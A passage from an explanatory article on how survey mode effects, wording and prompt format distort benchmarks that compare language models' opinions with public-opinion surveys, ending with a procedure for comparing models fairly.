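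On 21 GSS questions, the same model was as informative as 345 respondents, compared with 13 to 79 in the other six survey programmes. Bang and colleagues suspect that it had memorised published results. If so, it had also memorised any errors in those results, and reproducing them raised its benchmark score.

The models' errors also resembled each other. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93 percent of the time, and combining all 16 models raised the total worth only to 25. Bang and colleagues think the models draw on the same public information. Errors in the survey may also contribute, because they add the same apparent error to every model. The data can't separate the two explanations, since each question has only one survey result.

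They did find some evidence that another result was not caused by a stable pollster effect. Showing Claude Fable 5.2 the answers to other questions from the same weekly YouGov poll raised its worth from 30 to 54, but with the previous week's poll its worth was only 33. If the model had just learned how YouGov's results tend to differ from the truth, the previous week's poll should have helped almost as much.

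### "Don't know", countries and languages

How a benchmark handles people without an opinion can matter as much as its scoring formula. OpinionQA leaves refusals out of the main score and rescales the other answers to total 100 percent. The published examples from GlobalOpinionQA include "Don't know" as an answer a model can choose.

Pew Research Center's *Examining how survey mode affects Americans’ views of international affairs* shows how much this could affect GlobalOpinionQA. Before Pew moved the American part of its Global Attitudes survey online, it ran the questionnaire by telephone and on the web in 2020. Of 78 opinion questions, 57 differed between the two modes by at least four points on some answer, roughly the threshold for statistical significance, and 19 differed by ten or more. On the NATO question, item nonresponse was 16 points lower on the web, while favourable views were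 five points higher and unfavourable views ten points higher.

The table uses invented levels with differences of about that size.

| | Favourable (%) | Unfavourable (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 50 | 31 | 19 |
| Web | 55 | 41 | 4 |

A model that matches the telephone row exactly scores only about 0.8 against the web row under the Jensen–Shannon formula. Dropping the last column puts favourable views at 62 percent by telephone and 57 percent on the web, and the same model then scores 0.96 under the OpinionQA formula. Dropping the column assumes that people without an opinion would have split like everyone else, which was roughly true for the marijuana question in the GSS experiments but not for the question of whether courts are too harsh.

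Pew typically still interviews people in other countries face to face or by telephone. For any year after its American survey moved online, a benchmark that compares a model's similarity to different countries therefore also compares survey modes. This may make models look more American than they are, because in OpinionQA they rarely declined to answer, as in a web survey without a "don't know" button. Their refusal rates were as low as 1 or 2 percent. But such an effect could explain only part of the pattern that Durmus and colleagues found, because the model was also close to Canadians, Australians and some South Americans.

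*SimBench* gives models the official English version of every question, although many of the people surveyed answered in another language. This keeps translation skills from affecting the score, but because wording can differ between languages, the model and the respondents may not have answered the same question.

*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) describes how language models often give socially approved answers to sensitive questions and so diverge from survey data. People also give such answers when they talk to an interviewer. A model with this bias would therefore look more accurate when compared with a telephone poll than with a web poll, even if its answers were identical.

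The next table shows how far each study discusses errors in its human data.

| Study | Standard | Survey error discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues | Pew's American web panel | Social desirability and sensitivity to how specific a question is |
| Durmus and colleagues | Pew's global surveys, World Values Survey | "Measurement artifacts" in general, but not survey mode |
| Hu and colleagues | 20 datasets | No discussion of survey mode in the main text |
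| Gong and colleagues | Cooperative Election Study | Nonresponse, as a reason to use models |
| Bang and colleagues | Seven survey programmes and new polls | Mode and pollster effects, which they acknowledge but don't remove |

### When a shared error cancels and when it doesn't

Users of opinion benchmarks can reasonably reply to these criticisms that they mostly want to compare models or groups, so an error that affects every comparison equally may do no harm. They can also reply that surveys, despite their faults, may be the best source of information about what people think.

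The first reply works for many comparisons between models, as the pair that answered 20 and 30 percent shows. It works less well for determining whose opinions a model reflects, which is the question Santurkar and colleagues asked. In Pew's 2019 surveys, 54 percent of Republicans told a telephone interviewer that newcomers threaten American customs and values, and 67 percent said so online. Among Democrats, the figures were 15 and 20 percent. A model that answers 30 percent is 15 points from Democrats and 24 from Republicans by the telephone figures, but 10 and 37 points away by the online figures.

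| Standard | Score against Democrats | Score against Republicans | Tilt towards Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Online | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.27 |

The model's apparent tilt triples even though its answer doesn't change. Republicans shifted more than Democrats, but that explains only a little of the increase. If both parties had shifted by eight points, the tilt would still have grown to 0.25. When a model's answer lies between those of two groups and both groups shift in the same direction, one moves closer to the model and the other moves further away, so both shifts change the tilt in the same direction.

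For comparison, text-davinci-003 scored 0.711 against very liberal people and 0.661 against very conservative people, a tilt of 0.05. This average over nearly 1,500 questions is much safer than a result for one question, because mode differences can favour either side and partly cancel in a broad average. They may not cancel within a single topic, and Santurkar and colleagues also report which groups each model resembles on individual topics such as religion.

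Some findings are too large for any change of survey mode to overturn. When not instructed to answer as a member of any group, text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested assigned a 1.35 percent probability to preferring a strong economy over a good democracy, while 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy. We can conclude that these models understate disagreement without knowing which survey mode is more accurate.

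The second reply is also strong, because without surveys developers would have to infer public opinion from internet text, whose writers are not a random sample of any population, or from the people they pay to rate a model's answers. Santurkar and colleagues note that almost none of the raters described in an earlier OpenAI paper were 65 or older. A survey with a known mode effect of five points is a better guide to older people's opinions than a group of raters that includes very few of them.

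Model predictions are no substitute for surveys, because their errors are hard to check without one. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) proposes using a probability survey to measure how far off a model's predictions are and then correcting them, and applies this method to opinions in the GSS. If a model predicts that 64 percent of respondents support a policy and 70 percent say they do, the analyst adds six points to the model's predictions for similar people outside the survey. This guards against the model's errors, but any error in the survey's 70 percent carries over into the corrected predictions.

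### Training a model to match a survey

When survey results are training data, an error in them goes beyond giving a model the wrong score. It changes what the model says. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained four open models on 3,229 questions from Pew's panel. For each question and each of 22 groups, such as Southerners or college graduates, they adjusted the model to reduce this loss:

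**loss = sum over answers of survey share × log(survey share / model's share)**

The loss is zero only when the model's answers match the survey's. In the economic system example, a model that gives 60 percent has a loss of 0.022 against the web result of 70 percent, and training pushes it towards 70. The loss is calculated the same way whether the survey result reflects a change in opinion or a measurement effect.

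The training reduced the models' Wasserstein distance from OpinionQA by 32 to 46 percent compared with the best alternative for each model. The models also improved for age groups that weren't part of the training. For the largest model, Llama-3-70B, the distance fell from 0.138 to 0.094. Suh and colleagues compare this with a floor of 0.031, the distance they would expect from sampling error alone. They calculated the floor by resampling respondents from the same survey, so it doesn't include differences between survey modes. A good telephone survey of the same population could easily be more than 0.031 away from OpinionQA.

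The GSS results are the best evidence that such models learn more than the quirks of one web panel. On 133 GSS questions that were not used in training, the distance fell by 39 to 42 percent. Suh and colleagues point out that the two surveys differ in their respondents, calibration and other methods, so models that had mainly learned quirks of Pew's method should have improved much less on the GSS. But the models would also learn errors that both surveys share, such as missing the same kinds of people, and those errors would not reduce the improvement.

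Survey organisations could make the problem easier by labelling each answer with its mode. A model trained with those labels could then learn separate answers for interviewers and web forms, provided its data included both modes from the same period. The GSS surveys of 2022 and 2024 include both, but a series that switched completely from one year to the next has no such overlap.

### A redesign learned as moral change

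Opinions change, so a developer who wants a model to reflect the public would have to keep retraining it on new surveys. In the earlier invented poll on patriotism, the true share fell from 52 to 50 percent, but the recorded share fell from 62 to 52 when the survey moved to the web. A developer who trains the model on each survey will lower its answer by ten points, eight of which come from the move to the web.

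The usual checks would make the mistake look like an improvement. Before retraining, the model's estimate is 62 percent and it scores 0.90 against the new survey, which suggests that it is out of date. After retraining, it scores 1.00. If the developer then projects the trend by another step of the same size, the model's estimate will be 42 percent, when the real trend points to 48 percent.

A survey redesign can affect moral judgements in the same way. Web respondents in Pew's 2014 experiment were much less likely than telephone respondents to see a lot of discrimination against gay and lesbian people, so a model trained on telephone answers and then updated with web answers would wrongly learn that Americans had become less concerned about it. If the model also learned the opinions of separate groups, it could wrongly learn that black and white Americans' views on discrimination against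 black people had moved far apart.

It is uncertain how far this would spread beyond survey questions. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether opinions measured with multiple-choice questions also appear in ordinary conversation, and Suh and colleagues leave open how to make a model follow opinion over time. The danger is therefore a prediction about how such training would work, and none of these studies has shown it in a deployed model.

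### Filling gaps in the GSS record

In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) trained a model on GSS data from before and after the survey's redesign to estimate how people would have answered a question in years when the GSS didn't ask it. For example, the GSS has asked about a right to same-sex marriage regularly only since 2008, so its record can't show directly when support began to rise. They used answers from 68,846 people to 3,699 questions between 1972 and 2021.

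Their model represents each question, each respondent and each survey year as a list of 50 numbers. It gets the question's list by running the wording through a language model, and it learns the other two from the answers. It combines all three to predict the probability that a given person would agree. Averaging these predictions with the survey weights gives an estimate for the whole country in that year.

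The model's numbers for each year are meant to capture what was special about that year, such as the economic changes, elections and pandemic that Kim and Lee mention. But the numbers for 2021 must also reflect the switch to the web, the lower response rate and the new wording, because 2021 was the only year in their data with the new design. If the model estimates an unasked question for 2021, it will in effect estimate how the people who took part would have answered under that design. If that estimate is joined to those for earlier years, the series could show a sudden shift caused by the redesign rather than by a change in values.

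To test the model, they hid all the answers to some questions in some years and had it predict them. Given one person who agreed and one who didn't, the model gives the first a higher probability of agreeing 86 percent of the time. This is impressive, but we can learn little from it about the redesign, because adding ten points to every prediction for 2021 would leave the order of the people in that year unchanged. For the same reason, it isn't very reassuring that scrambling the numbers for the years lowered this measure only from 0.857 to 0.849.

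Kim and Lee also compared national averages, where a ten-point error would be visible. But for hidden GSS results from 2021, the correct answer comes from the same redesigned survey. Their comparison with polls by other organisations is more useful, because those organisations didn't all change their methods in the same year. Kim and Lee report that the model did well on this test. They also reduced every question to two answers, which removes some mode effects. In Pew's 2020 test, "not too much confidence" in Xi Jinping was 14 points more common on the web than by telephone, but the gap shrank to seven points when Pew combined the two negative answers.

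The redesign affects one survey year out of 33, so the trends up to 2018 should be largely unaffected. Researchers could check this by retraining the model without the 2021 data and seeing whether the earlier estimates change.

### Whether a model should follow the majority

Even a perfect survey would not settle whether a model should share the public's opinions. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways a model could reflect a diverse society. It could present all the reasonable answers to a question (Overton pluralism), adopt a particular perspective on request, or give each answer as often as a chosen population does (distributional pluralism).

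"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" suggests training on survey data as one way to achieve distributional pluralism, which it recommends mainly for simulating or studying a population. It warns that a model that copies a population will express harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that for a general chatbot it isn't clear which population to copy. Better interviewing would not solve either problem. Santurkar and colleagues also raise the first, using the example of racist views, which a model would have to reproduce to match some groups.

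Some later work aims for Overton pluralism instead. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for training a single small model to offer several perspectives in one response. Survey errors matter less for this goal, since a view deserves a mention whether 60 or 70 percent of people hold it, but they can still matter for minority views. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers could use polls to decide which answers are reasonable, by requiring a minimum level of support. If the minimum were 5 percent, a view that 4 percent express to an interviewer and 7 percent express on the web would be included only if the survey were done on the web.

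The right standard therefore depends on what the model is for. A company that wants to predict its next web survey should train on web answers, because any effect of the web format will also be part of the new results. A model that tells users what Americans believe needs the best available estimate of their actual opinions. Developers of a model that gives moral advice first have to decide how much weight, if any, public opinion should have.

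## How wording and format change a language model's own answers

Scoring a language model against a survey requires measuring both the public and the model, and either measurement can be wrong. A model may favour one side of a question when researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B", the other side when they swap the options, and neither when it can answer in its own words.

### Four ways to get an answer

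OpinionQA uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer letters. Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count the answers, let the model write freely and match its response to one of the options, or ask it to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each option.

Counting answers matches the letter probabilities only at one setting. A model draws each word at random, and a setting called temperature (T) controls how strongly it favours the likeliest words. If "A" has a probability of 0.6 and "B" has 0.4, then

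**share of "A" answers = 0.6^(1/T) / (0.6^(1/T) + 0.4^(1/T))**

At a temperature of 1, the model answers "A" 60 percent of the time. At 0.2 it does so 88 percent of the time, and near zero it always does. A researcher can therefore get almost uniform answers just by lowering the temperature, even when the model's underlying probabilities are divided.

Some models give nearly the same answer every time they are asked a question. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, tested a small open model on pairs of yes-or-no questions, and for 17 of 18 pairs the probabilities of the answer letters were close to 0 or 1. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B named only two different destinations when researchers asked it 300 times for a single destination of passengers leaving one airport, but listed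 35 when they asked once for percentages.

Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight ways of getting answers from ten open models, using 32 million simulated responses to American and German political surveys. They showed each question in four layouts, with the options lettered or written out, and in the original or reverse order. The table shows how closely a model's answers agreed across the four layouts, where 1 means the answers were always the same and 0 means they agreed no more than by chance.

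| Method | Models with 7–8 billion parameters | Models with 32–70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first word or letter | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Choosing one option in a fixed format | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free text, sorted afterwards | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Stated percentages | 0.41 | 0.60 |

Ahnert and colleagues advise against using probabilities. They also cite earlier work that found a model's most likely first word often doesn't match the answer it writes out. Percentages stated by the model generally came closest to the human results in predictions of how groups answer.

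But asking a model what percentage of Americans hold each view on abortion doesn't reveal whether its own answers lean one way, because it can estimate the split accurately while declining to take a side. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) adds that accurate percentages for each question don't show how one person's answers to different questions are related. A researcher who wants to know whether the same people support lower taxes and more spending needs simulated individuals.

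### The bias towards "A"

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, using letter probabilities, the standard method at the time. All the models were substantially biased towards whichever answer was labelled "A", and the small ones often chose almost nothing else. GPT-2 could seem to represent a population with far too many women or far too many men, depending on the order of the options in the question about sex.

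To remove this bias, they averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. Suppose a model answers "A" to a yes-or-no question 70 percent of the time, whatever "A" stands for. It will say yes 70 percent of the time when "yes" comes first and 30 percent when "no" does, for an average of 50. After the same averaging, models without chat training, large or small, gave each option a nearly equal share on every question. Chat models' answers varied more, but even GPT-4, which came closest to the census, was nearer to it than to equal shares on only 6 of the 25 questions.

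A model that divides its answers equally between options can appear to resemble a group. A model that splits 50/50 scores 0.95 by OpinionQA's formula against a group that splits 55/45, and 0.70 against one that splits 80/20. The first score is higher only because that group is more evenly divided.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in the Pew questions used for OpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that models without human feedback training were most like moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people on lower incomes, and that models reflected widowed people and those over 65 poorly. The groups these models most resembled had the most evenly divided answers in their demographic categories, while widowed people and those over 65 had the least evenly divided answers in theirs. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also raise the possibility that the apparent shift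 towards liberal, educated and wealthy people after human feedback training is an artefact.

The census questions alone would be weak evidence, because a model has no sex or health insurance and equal shares are a reasonable answer. The results for opinion questions cast more doubt on claims about whom a model resembles. However, three of the most heavily trained models didn't fit the pattern before the researchers randomised the order, so the pattern may not hold for all later models.

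### Do models react to wording as people do?

People who read a list tend to favour the first option, but the models' preference for "A" persisted even when "A" wasn't first. In 2023, Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions for human biases, such as agreeing with statements or being swayed by the order of the options. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the models generally didn't show the human pattern. Human feedback training made them less sensitive to changes that sway people but more sensitive to changes that don't.

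*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether models tend to agree in English, German and Polish. In English, the models leaned towards "no", the opposite of the human bias. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) used World Values Survey questions in more than 167,000 simulated interviews. Larger models were generally more stable, but all nine models favoured the last option. Correcting for the "A" bias of 2023 could therefore have made these results worse.

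Kang tested whether a language model's answers follow a pattern found in human polls. When pollsters reverse the order of two yes-or-no questions, the share of people who answer yes to each may change, but the share who give different answers to the two usually stays about the same. In a 1997 Gallup poll on whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest, that share was 22.1 percent in one order and 22.5 percent in the other. Kang couldn't tell whether the model followed this pattern for a human-like reason, because almost all its answers were certain and they changed with the labels.

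### Which effects remain in newer models

Some order effects now look small. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, reports that listing an option first raised its share by only 2.1 points, and that changing which letter stood for which answer had no effect. In 83 percent of question-model pairs, the model gave the same answer in all 33 attempts. GPT-5-mini was an exception. Option order moved its answers by up to 23 points towards the last option in yes-or-no questions, but by up to 16 points towards the first when it restated its view more freely.

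Bang and colleagues found that rewording a request to estimate percentages also changed the strongest models' accuracy only slightly. Having the models simulate 16 individuals was not consistently more accurate than asking for the percentages directly. These findings concern average accuracy, so the estimates for particular questions may still have changed.

Part of the apparent improvement in newer models since 2023 may come from a change in how researchers measure their answers. The 2023 study used letter probabilities, while the newer tests collected answers or estimates. In Ahnert and colleagues' test, changing only the method raised agreement across layouts from 0.27 to 0.74 in the same large models.

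Stable answers can also be wrong. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), researchers had OpenAI's GPT-6-sol answer survey questions on the environment and low birth rates as simulated people. The simulated results differed from the real ones by an average of 31 points with the options in their original order, 33 in random order and 29 with only two choices. On housing, 99 percent of the simulated people put dedicated housing supply among their top two choices, compared with 34 percent of real respondents.

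Other effects clearly persist:

- The order of the questions can matter. When researchers shuffled a 36-item Korean questionnaire, the average scores of simulated respondents played by Google's Gemini rose by 0.05 to 0.30 on five-point scales, according to *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026).
- Some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found such leanings even in current reasoning models.
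- Models use rating scales differently from people. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), 27 percent of human answers were at the ends of the scale, compared with 2 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's. The models also distinguished less sharply than people between a statement and one worded in the opposite direction.

Language models seem to answer opinion questions less consistently than factual ones when the prompt changes. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested four families of open models and measured how often the most common answer to a question appeared across versions of the prompt. The average was 0.79 for questions about opinions and values and 0.85 for questions with a correct answer. Paraphrasing had a mild effect on the opinion questions (0.89), while changing the order of the options seemed to have a much larger one (0.33).

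The last figure may be unreliable. Kamal and colleagues tracked the correct answer as they shuffled the options, but opinion questions have no correct answer. If they compared answer letters for those questions, rather than the options the letters stood for, even a model that always chose the same option would have scored badly.

### Better for individuals, worse for the population

A prompt can improve a simulation in one respect and harm it in another. Suppose 50 of 100 people support a policy. With one prompt, a model predicts 50 supporters but is right about 60 people. With another, it predicts 70 supporters, including 47 of the 50 actual supporters, and is right about 74 people. The second prompt predicts individuals' views more accurately but overestimates support by 20 percentage points.

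In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (November 2026), Huang and Lee gave three models the sex, age, education, income, religion and party of 340 respondents to the 2022 GSS. They asked the models to predict whether each person agreed that vaccines are safe, and how much confidence that person had in the federal government to ensure the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. The six prompts put party first, in the middle or last in the profile, and presented the profile as either a casual description addressed to "you" or a formal survey record listing characteristics.

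They measured individual accuracy with a weighted kappa:

**kappa = 1 − mean squared error / error expected if predictions and answers were unrelated**

Kappa rose in 23 of 24 comparisons between prompts, though only seven of the increases remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The overall distribution usually improved too, except for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on confidence in the government. On average, the formal prompts raised its kappa by 0.046 but moved its distribution further from the real one by a Wasserstein distance of 0.036, equivalent to moving 3.6 percent of the answers one step in the wrong direction. The formal prompts did not worsen the distribution for the other two models.

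Even the gain for individuals is doubtful here, because Claude's squared error rose slightly. Kappa can still go up when predictions become more spread out, because that raises the error expected by chance. In a follow-up experiment, presenting the profile as a list brought Claude's distribution closer to the real one, while the formal wording moved it further away.

The harm was small, and Huang and Lee chose their comparisons after looking at the results. The choice of model mattered much more. With the basic prompt, GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree that vaccines are safe, while Claude predicted that 34 percent would disagree, compared with the 4 percent who actually did. All three models almost never predicted the neutral answer, which 26 percent of respondents had chosen.

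### When a new prompt looks like new values

Developers and researchers often change the prompt when they test a new model. They may add a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the question), ask for full sentences instead of answer letters, or ask several questions at once. If the answers then differ from the old model's, the cause could be the model, the prompt or both, just as a shift in human survey results could come from a change in opinion or from moving the survey online.

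In this invented example, the figures are the percentage of answers in favour of a policy.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 65 |
| New model | 62 | 72 |

Comparing the old model on the old prompt with the new model on the new prompt would show a rise of 12 points. With the prompt held constant, the rise is 2 points on the old prompt and 7 on the new one. Switching from the old prompt to the new one adds 5 points for the old model and 10 for the new model, so testing both prompts on only the new model would miss this difference.

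*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested whether adding a tag such as "right?" made 106 models more likely to agree, and found that the trend across releases depended on the wording. With one wording, later releases tended to resist the tag more, although this result depended heavily on OpenAI's GPT models and on models that rarely agreed anyway. With another wording, which let a model approve an option as good enough, every generation resisted the tag, and release order didn't predict how much. A researcher who used only the first wording might report that developers had gradually made their models less sycophantic.

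A model's answers may shift even when the prompt stays fixed, because a company can update a model without changing its name. When Huang and Lee repeated their basic prompt one to two months later, GPT-5.4-mini's distribution on vaccine safety moved 0.085 closer to the real one, and Claude's moved 0.044 further away. They couldn't tell whether updates or variation between runs caused these shifts.

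### How to compare two models

Researchers can control a model's test conditions far better than a pollster can control an interview. They can start a new conversation for every question, so that no earlier answer affects the next, and put the same question to the same model in every format. A sound comparison could proceed as follows:

1. Decide whether to measure the model's own answers or its predictions about a population. Don't compare one with the other.
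2. Choose a reference prompt with the survey's exact wording and use it for every model. Record the model version, date, temperature and system prompt.
3. Write several equivalent prompts before seeing any results. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), scores varied by between 1 and 13 points across three versions with the same information.
4. Randomise the order of the options and the labels attached to them. For rating scales, reverse the scale half the time, as the researchers did in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) after finding that reversal shifted a small model's answers by about a fifth of the scale.
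5. Ask each question separately, or shuffle the questions for each simulated person, as in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026).
6. Use at least two response formats, such as a fixed choice and free text, and draw dozens of answers in each. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) also recommends several measures of fit, because two common ones were only weakly correlated.
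7. If the prompt has to change, run the old and new prompts on both models while the old one is still available.
8. Report the result for each prompt and format, along with the average and the spread.

Repeating one prompt a thousand times shows only how precisely researchers have measured the answer to that prompt. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) therefore proposes a statistical test that allows for variation in answers between equivalent prompts.

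Two models can differ clearly even when each one's answers vary widely between prompts. Suppose four prompts give 52, 60, 55 and 63 percent for the old model and 55, 64, 57 and 67 percent for the new one. Each model's answers vary by more than ten points, but the new model's figure is two to four points higher on every prompt. If the changes were instead +12, −6, +9 and −2 points, the average change would be the same, but we couldn't safely conclude that the model's values had changed.

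### Should a model copy human wording effects?

A model used to predict surveys should get credit for reproducing human wording effects. A model that predicted 50 percent support for more spending on both "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" would be consistent, but it would miss each of the 2018 GSS results by more than 20 points. It also would not show a pollster that the choice of phrase matters.

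A model used for advice should lose credit if its answers conflict when a question is reworded. Some people answer no both when asked whether the government should forbid a speech and when asked whether it should allow it. A model that did the same would give conflicting advice to two users who worded the question differently.

The same model can pass both tests by estimating that far fewer people will support spending when it is called "welfare", while giving the same advice about the budget under either name. A benchmark that combines predictions and advice in one score would reward sensitivity to wording in the predictions and penalise it in the advice.

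A model should get credit for prediction only if it also gets the right effects. A model that reacts to every change of wording will match some human effects by accident, so a fair test needs changes that don't affect people's answers as well as changes that do. It also needs new experiments, because a model may have memorised a result as well known as the one on welfare.
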